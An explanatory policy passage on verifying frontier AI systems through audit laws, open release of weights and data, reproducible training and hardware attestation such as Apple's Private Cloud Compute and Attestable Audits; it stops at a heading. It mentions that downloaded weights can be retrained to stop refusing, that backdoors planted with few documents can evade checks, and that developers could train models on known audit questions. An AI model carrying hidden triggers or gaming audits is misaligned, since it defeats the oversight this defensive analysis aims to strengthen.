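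SB 813 does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations. Developers may still want an audit, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have created a commission to publish both minimum standards and more advanced safety standards, but the signed law does not include one.

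The second law sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must avoid ties that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people moving between auditors and audited companies in either direction, so the final law seems weaker on this point.

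The two states' timetables are poorly aligned. Illinois's audit requirement begins on the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's registry is due.

Virginia has only commissioned a study of independent verification organisations. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for them is feasible and, if it recommends one, to consider licensing (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission must report by November 1, 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *Chapter 426*). The measure passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), an organisation that welcomed the law and employs one of the contributors to the 2026 audit proposal.

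The earliest deadlines come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains.) On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

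### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law and the White House accord, the developer hires its own auditor, which gives an auditor who wants the next contract a reason to be lenient. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* answers that auditors stake their reputations on their work. The coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts and collapsed as a result. But the example also supports the concern about leniency, since the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

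Illinois and California both forbid payments that depend on an audit's result, and Illinois also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent the most direct conflicts of interest, but the hope of future work could still influence an auditor. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. That limit is hard to meet in a field with so few clients. A firm whose only income was equal fees from six developers would get about 17% from each. The 2026 proposal acknowledges that AI may need a higher limit.

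A better remedy is for someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, perhaps through a fund to which all developers contribute. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026, but the new state laws do not require any. Brundage and colleagues also call for a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board the United States created after Enron to oversee company auditors. It would inspect audits, perhaps by having a second team repeat them, and could withdraw an auditor's credentials. California's registry is a modest step towards this because the state can investigate auditors and remove them.

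Some advocates of auditing have a stake in it. Contributors to the 2026 proposal include staff from METR, which already reviews developers' safety work, and from UL Solutions, a product-testing company. This is a reason to look closely at claims about how much auditing the industry needs, though it doesn't undermine the argument that confidential information needs independent review.

### Too few auditors and too few standards

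Few people understand both frontier AI and auditing, and many AI experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. They also propose accreditation with a basic tier and specialist qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under a lead auditor, which would let university researchers learn the job.

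Fear of lawsuits could also discourage auditors from taking on the riskiest systems. A small firm whose critical report lowers a developer's share price might face a claim it can't afford to fight, even if it acted in good faith. The proposal recommends narrow legal protection for auditors who follow established practice, designed so that victims of an AI accident still have someone to sue.

These measures will take time. Illinois left about 18 months between signing its law and the first audits, but the White House deadline fell only four weeks after Reuters reported it. Companies in a hurry may hire whichever auditors are available.

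The lack of standards may be a more serious problem than the shortage of people. There are no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, and the laws contain few substantive safety requirements to audit against. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend. Without good criteria, a company can pass an audit that examined the wrong things.

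The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. A 2021 New York City law, for example, required audits of AI hiring tools, but the center says the law was apparently too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, opposed Virginia's bill, objecting to mandatory verification "without clear evidence of improved consumer protection or public safety." Virginia's decision to study the idea first partly addresses that objection.

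Auditors can check specific claims before complete standards exist. If a developer states that a model got a certain score on a particular test, an auditor can repeat the test. Disclosure laws help by making companies put such claims in writing. This method is much less useful for vague promises, and it can't show whether a truthful company is safe enough.

### Keeping an audit current

A yearly audit, as in Illinois, suits things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release and how the company handles incidents. It works poorly for a deployed model because the developer can change the system right after the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine management once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they arise, and monitor the running service automatically.

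Each certificate would also name the model version and safety settings it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. Companies that hold information-security certificates already work under a similar rule, but AI systems change much more often, and nobody has settled how large a change should count as material. Certificates will lapse very often if the threshold is too low, and will stay in force through many unannounced updates if it is too high.

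## The case for releasing weights, data and code

Auditors see only what a developer agrees to show them, and the next update can make their findings out of date. A researcher who has downloaded the weights avoids both problems. They can run any test, switch off any filter and look inside the network without asking permission, and the developer can't update or recall their copy. Anyone who doubts the results can download the same file, confirm its hash and repeat the test years later.

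Releasing a model's weights also makes it easy to verify which model is running. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can check the file's hash itself, without needing proof from a remote server.

Inspection by many people matters partly because many products depend on a few models. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that about 200 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, account for nearly half of its downloads. A flaw in one of those models can spread widely, and no single team of auditors will think of every useful test.

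Some advocates want developers to release the training data and code as well as the weights. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, argues in *Olmo 3* that sharing only the finished model hides the context people need to adapt it. People also need that context to check the model. Someone with the weights can discover that a model favours one political party, but needs the training data to look for the cause.

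### Degrees of openness

A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, even if the developer reveals almost nothing about how it made them. Most well-known "open" models, including those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, are open in this sense.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Its *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025) presents the definition as a response to the many models that developers claimed were open. The definition requires more than the weights. Developers must also release the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They don't have to release the data itself, which they may have no right to share.

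Developers of fully open models publish the training data, or the means to rebuild it, along with the code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The best-known examples are Ai2's OLMo family and Apertus, a Swiss model from two universities and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of the model with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The developers release scripts that reconstruct the training text from public collections.

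The analyst firm RedMonk describes a G7 scheme that sorts models into four tiers of openness. The tiers depend on whether developers release the weights, the code for running the model, the training code and the training data, and on any restrictions on use. Only models with open data reach the top tier.

### Popular models rarely come with their data

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Yet its introduction praises the Swiss consortium for releasing everything, including the data. The most likely explanation is that Mozilla chose the sixteen for their prominence, and fully open models are not prominent. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese developers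 had built seven of those eight.

Mozilla's standard is also somewhat unclear, because beside the finding Mozilla lists the ten points of the older definition of open-source software, which has no requirement about training data. The finding is good evidence that popular developers don't release their training data, but not good evidence that full release is impossible.

In the 2025 transparency index, too, three of the most influential developers of open models disclosed less on average than large companies that keep their weights secret. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 out of 100, Wan and colleagues report, while the index's group averages imply a score of about 40 for the four large companies with closed flagship models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81. Some of the difference may come from participation, because neither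 DeepSeek nor Alibaba submitted a report. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre that publishes the index, lists the models it assessed for those two companies as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, which anyone can download.

### What outsiders can check in OLMo

The easiest check on a fully open model is to compare files. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) did this with OLMo 2, a family that Ai2 released before Olmo 3. It found that the main download of the 1-billion-parameter model did not match the checkpoint that Ai2's documentation calls final. The main downloads of several other OLMo 2 models matched a named checkpoint exactly. The mismatch may be only a labelling mistake, but outsiders could not have found a similar mistake in a closed service.

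Outsiders can also trace an answer back to the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual, and shows up to ten documents for each. If OLMo writes that the Space Needle was "built for the 1962 World Fair", the user can open a document containing those words and often find the document's original web page.

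Searching all 4.6 trillion tokens from start to finish for every answer would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues built an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. The tool can then look up a phrase much like a word in a dictionary. A search takes about 4.5 seconds on average on one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

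A match shows that the words were in the training data but does not prove that they caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. The tool also misses text that has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables and found that it often failed to rank the true source first once a snippet was longer than about 15 tokens. Still, exact search lets the novelist who suspects a company of training on her books look for a distinctive sentence from one of them, which California's data law does not enable her to do.

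A more ambitious check is to repeat part of the training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, a late stage in which the model is trained on 50 billion tokens of selected text. They started from the checkpoint Ai2 had saved just before that stage and used the same text in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the pieces with documents of their own. These documents came from closely matched pairs, and a coin flip decided which one of each pair to include. By comparing their model with Ai2's, they could measure how training on a particular document affects a model.

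Training on a document once left very little trace. The researchers' preplanned test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents when set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of the others. Later refinements raised this to 31.4%. These figures overstate what a real investigator could detect, because the test used Ai2's otherwise identical run for comparison, and an investigator would have nothing so close. Collections of documents were much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the documents.

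Their results also show why the recipe matters, not only the weights. An investigator who could train a similar model from the published recipe would need 14 pairs to do as well, while one who had only the checkpoint from before mid-training would need 87.

Repeating one stage of training costs much less than repeating all of it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at $2 an hour each. Mid-training took about a day and a half, or roughly $74,000 at the same price. A government institute or a well-funded laboratory can afford that, but most university groups cannot. Ettinger and colleagues also released smaller samples of the data for cheaper experiments.

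Smaller models make a complete rerun practical. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five fully open models, released on November 30, 2026, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining, the main part of the work, takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs for the smallest model and about a week on 16 such machines for the largest. However, hardly anyone relies on models this small for important decisions, so checking them matters less than checking larger ones.

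### Was this really the training data?

A developer could publish one dataset and train on another, or leave out a few documents. An outsider could rerun the training and compare the weights, but they usually differ slightly even if the developer published the real training data. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips group them differently. The tiny differences build up over a long training run, so the outsider can't easily tell whether rounding or tampering caused the mismatch.

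In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue that even fully open models such as OLMo and Apertus are not fully verifiable. Approximate checks could miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, because a developer can plant one with only a few pieces of data. The OLMo experiment supports their concern, because a single document usually left too little trace to identify.

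Their remedy, developed at the company Gensyn, is Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters whose training anyone can repeat exactly. The training software adds numbers in a fixed order on every type of chip and calculates each random number from a starting value and its position in the sequence. It also keeps the training text in the same order, however many machines take part. An outsider can replay a single training step on one ordinary computer and should get the published result, down to the last bit. If the results differ, the developer did something other than what it declared.

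No ordinary computer could replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. The guarantee depends on volunteers doing this, because a developer could hide a change in a step that nobody replays. Fixing the order of the calculations also slows them, and nobody has shown that the method works for a model as large as the leading ones. Mathematical proofs of training are meant to solve the same problem without requiring the developer to publish the data.

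### Is the service running the published weights?

Releasing a model's weights helps outsiders investigate whether a website offering the model is using those weights, because they can run the model themselves and compare its answers with the website's. The release alone does not show this, since any host, including the developer, could run a compressed version or add hidden instructions.

People who run an open model on their own machines don't have to trust a host's word about what it is running, but they have fewer models to choose from. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below the overall leader on a general index of ability, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below. Developers in Mozilla's survey named infrastructure and computing costs more often than any other obstacle to using open models, at 27%. Many users of open models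 will therefore keep relying on hosts.

### Misuse

The main objection to open release is that nobody can take it back. If someone finds that a closed model can help build a biological weapon, the developer can add a filter for everyone the same day, suspend accounts and search its records for earlier attempts. The developer can do none of this for copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

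Supporters of release reply that a model should be judged by how much danger it adds to what is already available. An open model that provides no more information than a library or last year's open models gives an attacker little new, while researchers can study it without restrictions. This argument is convincing for models such as OLMo and Apertus, but it gets weaker as open models improve. Mozilla estimates that open models reach the abilities of closed models about 4.4 months later, judging by the length of the tasks they can complete.

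That figure supports both sides. If an equally capable open model will appear within months anyway, blocking one release achieves little. But four months could give defenders valuable time to fix vulnerable software before attackers can use a model without safeguards or monitoring. Governments have so far been reluctant to impose a ban. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September 2026 that Washington had recently debated one and decided against it.

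Developers can reduce the danger by removing hazardous material before training, so that the model never learns it. If they publish the training data, outsiders can check that the material is gone. However, someone who finds the material elsewhere could still train the model on it, and a very capable model might work out some of it unaided.

The objection is most serious for the most capable models, whose safety claims also most need checking. Publishing the weights so that anyone can test a claim about weapons could create the risk that the claim is meant to rule out. Publishing only the data and code would be safer, but it would still help a hostile state train its own copy if it had enough chips. For these models, the case for confidential audits or built-in proof seems stronger, because neither requires publishing the weights.

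### Copyright

Publishing training data can mean republishing other people's work, and it gives authors evidence to use in court. Developers have reason to worry about such lawsuits. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even their search tool could make copyrighted or personal text in the training data easier to find.

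The Apertus team tried to show that a developer can publish its data sources and still respect their owners. It used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had opted out of crawling by AI companies. It also applied the opt-outs recorded in January 2025 to older copies of the web, so owners who had objected only recently could keep their earlier pages out. For the later stages of training, it removed data whose licences did not allow this use.

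The team also changed the training to discourage copying. Their method, called the Goldfish objective, does not reward the model for predicting certain tokens in each passage, which makes the passage harder to learn word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this suppressed verbatim recall even of texts the model had seen 128 times.

This only partly answers the objection. Failing to block a crawler is not the same as giving permission, and a novelist can't opt out on behalf of a website that copied her book. The restrictions may also have made the model weaker. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 39.7 in mathematics and 23.3 in coding before its final training, against 61.9 and 39.7 for an Olmo 3 model less than half its size. But Ai2 was testing a rival to its own model, and Apertus devoted about 40% of its training text to languages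 other than English, so the scores don't show how much the copyright rules weakened the model.

### Competition and money

Open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue, according to the Open Source Initiative, which cites Mozilla's first report. The trade-secret objection to disclosure laws is also stronger against full release, because full release gives rivals the data and methods themselves.

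Some developers have reasons to release weights anyway. According to the trade publication UC Today, Mozilla sees Chinese releases as deliberate industrial policy because a government directive promotes open weights as a way to win users abroad and depend less on the United States. People can adopt the models without seeing the training data, which may help explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba release their weights but disclose so little else.

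Fully open models have mostly relied on public or charitable money. Ai2 received $152 million in 2025 from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia, which benefits when more people train and run their own models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) traces the decision to build Apertus to the opening of Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with 11,000 GPUs, and to a wish for national control over AI.

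With this support, fully open models have achieved good results at moderate sizes. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 70.9 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size, although it trailed by ten points on graduate-level science questions. Olmo was trained on about a sixth as much text. Other teams can also build on the published work. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a new family of models trained on Ai2's data, with 386 saved states released so that others can resume training from any of them. Matching the largest closed models with fully open ones would probably cost far more than these funders have provided so far.

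## The case for services that prove which software they run

People who use AI models on someone else's machines need a way to check what those machines are running. The machines can supply evidence of this themselves, signed by their hardware. The user's device can check the evidence before it sends each question, so the check doesn't go out of date as an audit does. The developer can keep its weights secret, because the device needs only their hash. The check catches honest mistakes as well as lies.

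### Measuring the software

The evidence of which software a service runs comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that engineers often call an enclave. It addresses two problems that *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes: whoever runs a computer can normally read everything on it, and can run one program while claiming to run another.

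Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A technician who reads the memory from outside should find only scrambled data, though researchers have bypassed this protection on some chips.

Remote attestation deals with the second. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. A server starts up in layers, from the firmware to the operating system to the programs that run the model. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control. These hashes are called measurements, and the chip signs the full list. An operator who altered the operating system could not hide the change, because the firmware would have recorded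 the new hash before the operating system started.

The user's device checks that the signature on the report leads back to the manufacturer's certificate and that the hashes match software it accepts. It also checks that the report contains a random number the device has just sent, which stops the server from reusing an old report. The report includes a new public key made inside the enclave, and the device encrypts the user's question to that key. Mortensen (2025) explains in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that without this last step, a server could present a valid report and then give the device a different recipient's key.

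The chip measures software when it loads, so the signed report does not cover later changes. If the operating system accepts remote logins, an administrator could log in after the chip has signed the report and change the program. Trask and colleagues therefore want enclave software to have no remote login and tight restrictions on what it can send out.

Designers also decide what to measure. A model's weights are often too large to include in the software that the chip measures at startup, so the enclave has to load them later and hash them separately. Without that separate hash, the report can identify the programs accurately but not the model they are running.

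A hash doesn't explain what a program does. The clearest way to find out is a reproducible build, in which the same public source code always produces exactly the same program. Anyone can then build the program, hash it and compare the result with the server's report. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substituted program. Users still have to trust the manufacturer for the chip's lowest-level firmware, because its source code is secret.

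### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

The device needs a list of software hashes to accept. If the company sent the list directly to each device, it could send one user a special list that includes the hash of server software built to secretly record her questions. With a transparency log, the company has to publish the list where everyone can see it.

The idea comes from web security. A bank's website shows browsers that it belongs to the bank by presenting a certificate signed by a certification authority. A careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate for the bank's address to a criminal. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the 2021 revision of the system's rules, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain that the logs do not prevent false certificates but let the bank notice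 them. They expect browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would leave authorities little choice but to record them all. They also note that the same method could record any kind of data, and software releases are an obvious use.

A phone can't download a whole log each time it asks a question, so the log arranges its entries in a structure called a Merkle tree, which makes short proofs possible. Suppose the log has eight entries, one for each software release. It hashes each entry to get h1 to h8. It then hashes these in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one hash is left:

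h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8)

h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

The log's operator signs the root. Changing any entry changes its hash, every hash above it and therefore the root.

Suppose the phone has to check whether release 3 is in the log. It has the entry for release 3 and the signed root, and the log sends it the three hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The phone hashes the entry to get h3 and combines it with h4 to get h34. It then combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and h1234 with h5678 to get the root. If the result equals the signed root, release 3 is in the log, because nobody can in practice find other values that lead to the same root. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof, and they let the phone check release 3 without the other seven entries.

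Each additional hash doubles the number of entries that a proof can cover. Three hashes cover 8 entries, four cover 16, and twenty cover 1,048,576. A proof for a log with a million entries therefore needs only twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

The log uses a consistency proof to show that it has kept its older entries, which an inclusion proof doesn't show. Suppose a researcher saved the root, H(h1234, h56), when the log had six entries. The log now has eight entries and sends her h1234, h56 and h78. She rebuilds the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If both match, the first six entries are the same as before, since the same two hashes stand for them in both trees. If she had saved the root at four entries, she would need only h5678, because the old root would be h1234 itself. For a million entries, a consistency proof never needs more than 21 hashes.

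Neither proof can reveal that a log keeps two trees. A dishonest operator could show the public one tree and a targeted user another, with an added release that records her questions. Each tree would pass every test on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and say people must treat a log as a trusted third party until better safeguards exist. Users can detect this by comparing the signed roots they have seen, because two roots for the same number of entries should be identical. But the targeted user's device has to share its root with someone outside the operator's control. The risk is greatest when the company that writes the software also runs the log.

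Software logs also depend more on expert readers than certificate logs do. A bank knows which certificates it ordered and can spot a false one at once, but few users can tell what a software release does. Mortensen warns that publishing a program doesn't make it trustworthy, and that somebody still has to examine it. With a log, a company that wants to spy on its users must either put the spying software on permanent public record or leave it out and have every device refuse to connect.

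### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple put this design into a service for ordinary phone users. Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in June 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on the user's own device. (Meta has since announced a similar design for WhatsApp.) Apple set five requirements for it:

| Requirement | What it means | An example of how Apple meets it |
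|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it | Servers discard their storage keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, without relying on staff to follow a policy | Servers can run only code that Apple has signed |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff cannot get round the protections, even during an outage | Servers have no remote login |
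| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one person's requests | An outside company's relay hides the user's internet address |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can test Apple's promises and confirm that they inspected the software actually in use | Apple publishes its software and records it in a public log |

The requirement for enforceable guarantees reflects the difference between promising not to keep data and being unable to keep it. A company that is able to keep data may be legally required to do so. Mortensen gives the example of a court order that required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI had to keep new logs until September 2025.

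To make a request, the phone first obtains a single-use credential that shows it may use the service but can't be traced back to the phone. Mortensen compares this to an arcade coin, which works in any machine without revealing who bought it. The phone's traffic passes through the relay to a load balancer, a program that shares out work among servers. The load balancer can't identify who sent the request, so it can't steer a particular person towards a server that an attacker controls. It offers the phone a small group of servers. The phone checks each server's certificate and looks for its measured software in the log, then encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.

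Apple records the measurements of all the code running on these servers in the log. It also publishes the complete software images (the programs in the form the servers run them), and promises to do so within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. A harmful release could therefore run for about three months before outsiders can examine it. Apple could not later pass off a cleaner version as the original, because the log would already contain the original's hash.

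Apple publishes source code for only some components, including the program on the user's device that checks servers and the filter that controls which records can leave a server. It doesn't offer reproducible builds of the whole system, so researchers can work out what most of it does only by studying the finished programs, which takes more skill and time than reading source code.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced tools in October 2024 that let anyone with a suitable Mac download each release, check the log's consistency and run the server software in a simulated machine. Researchers can also modify the software to see how it responds. Apple offers up to $1 million for reporting a remote attack that takes full control of the code handling requests, and up to $100,000 for reporting a way to run code that the measurements don't cover.

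*Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, August 2026) reported that Drinor Selmanaj had found a flaw that let an attacker write files with the highest level of access and redirect some of the service's operating data. Attestation can't protect users from a flaw like this, because the flaw is in the logged software itself. But the case supports Apple's decision to invite inspection.

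### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

Until June 2026, the service ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Apple then announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would go to Google Cloud, where they would run on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Google's Titan chip would help check that each machine starts up correctly. Apple had built its new models with Google, using the technology behind Google's Gemini, and the most demanding tasks needed the hardware in Google Cloud. Apple's own servers remain in use.

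The five requirements stay the same, and Apple keeps control of the software. Its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple also promises to publish all of the programs running on Google's machines. This matters because users of ordinary enclave services have to trust the software inside the enclave and treat the rest of the machine as hostile, whereas Apple must also measure and publish the software outside the enclave. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that Google and Apple made this outer software open source so that others can inspect it.

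The move to Google's servers also changes who has to be honest. Trask and colleagues say an enclave's guarantee holds unless the cloud operator and the chip maker collude against the user. Apple is both on its original servers, but on Google's they are mostly separate companies, and Apple requires evidence from at least two independent suppliers for components that could leak personal data.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes a more sceptical observer, the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who sees the design as an engineering solution to Apple's dependence on Google's models. Sandhu also asks what would happen if a government made a demand that Apple would have fought but Google had to obey. If the design works, Google has no readable user data to hand over. But some protections were missing during the preview in summer 2026, and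 Apple said only that it was gradually moving towards the full set.

### What the user learns

Successful checks confirm that the phone has reached Apple-certified hardware running a release that appears in the log, and that no other machine can read the request. The user usually sees none of this. Trask and colleagues hope that attestation will eventually be as simple for users as the padlock browsers show for encrypted websites.

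The user does not learn whether the model is safe. All five requirements concern privacy and security, not the model's answers or actions. A model that gave dangerous medical advice would pass every check as long as Apple had logged the software and the servers kept the question private. Apple's research tools run demonstration models, so they are little use for testing the model that answers users.

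Apple commissions quarterly reports from an outside auditor on how it sets up and protects the servers, but these don't fill this gap. Apple states that the auditor offers no opinion or assurance about Apple's AI services.

The same mechanism could also verify that an answer came from the model tested in a safety report, since Apple already protects its model files from tampering in the same way as its code. This would require publishing a hash of the tested model and including the running model's hash in the servers' signed evidence.

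Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, already does part of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an Azure service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the model's hidden instructions). Including the system prompt is an advance, because a developer can change a model's behaviour considerably by rewriting its instructions, without changing its weights. But an independent party has not necessarily tested the versions that the company approves.

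### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Cambridge, describes a way to link the two. The design is for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer won't hand over its weights, and the auditor won't reveal the test questions because the developer could train the model to answer them. Both are using machines that belong to a third company. The design has three protocols, for preparing the model, testing it and using it.

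The preparation protocol is optional. It addresses the problem that enclaves often have too little memory for a large model. The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which makes a smaller version by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation). The enclave hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that the small one came from the large one.

In the audit protocol, a new enclave starts and publishes a signed report of its software and an encryption key. The developer checks the report and uploads the model, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the code that marks the answers. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops either side's code from interfering with anything else. It produces a single overall result and signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model and the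 test. The statement goes into a transparency log, and the enclave shuts down.

The inference protocol is for people who use the model after the audit. An enclave downloads the statements from the log, and the developer loads the model into the enclave. The enclave hashes the model and stops if it isn't the audited one. The user sends an encrypted question and gets back the answer, with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, the user can take this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

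This would let a user check both that a particular model got the result in the safety report and that the same model produced the answer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that, after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use the method in court to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

The statement can't show that the test was any good. If the questions are secret, the public sees only their hash and the result, and a useless test has as valid a hash as a demanding one. In the Cambridge design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test in advance, so users depend on their judgement.

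### Separating the cost of the enclave from the cost of the processor

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They ran a quantised version on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPUs, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising news articles and responding to toxic messages. For comparison, they ran the same quantised version on ordinary CPUs without an enclave, and a higher-precision version on a GPU.

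| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU version ($5.80 versus $0.12). Most of the increase came from moving from a GPU to CPUs, which multiplied the cost by about 21.7. Adding the enclave multiplied it by a further 2.2. The introduction to *Attestable Audits* gives 21.7 as the cost of the whole system relative to a GPU, but in the results that figure is for CPUs without an enclave.

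Even the factor of 2.2 overstates the cost of the enclave's protections. The enclave reduced the speed by only about 10%. The rest of the increase came from renting a larger machine, at twice the hourly price, to get the same number of processor cores for the model. The prototype is therefore decent evidence that the protections themselves add little to the cost, and that the main obstacle in 2025 was the lack of enclaves with GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expected that such enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

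The small model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge than the large one on the GPU, mainly because it was less precise and could read less text at once. The preparation protocol is meant to let an audit of the small model count for the large one, but it proves only that one came from the other, and the two may behave differently. On toxic responses they differed by one answer in 500, so the small model might be an adequate substitute for some tests and a poor one for others. Auditors don't need a substitute if the enclave can hold the full model.

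### Tests inside GPU enclaves

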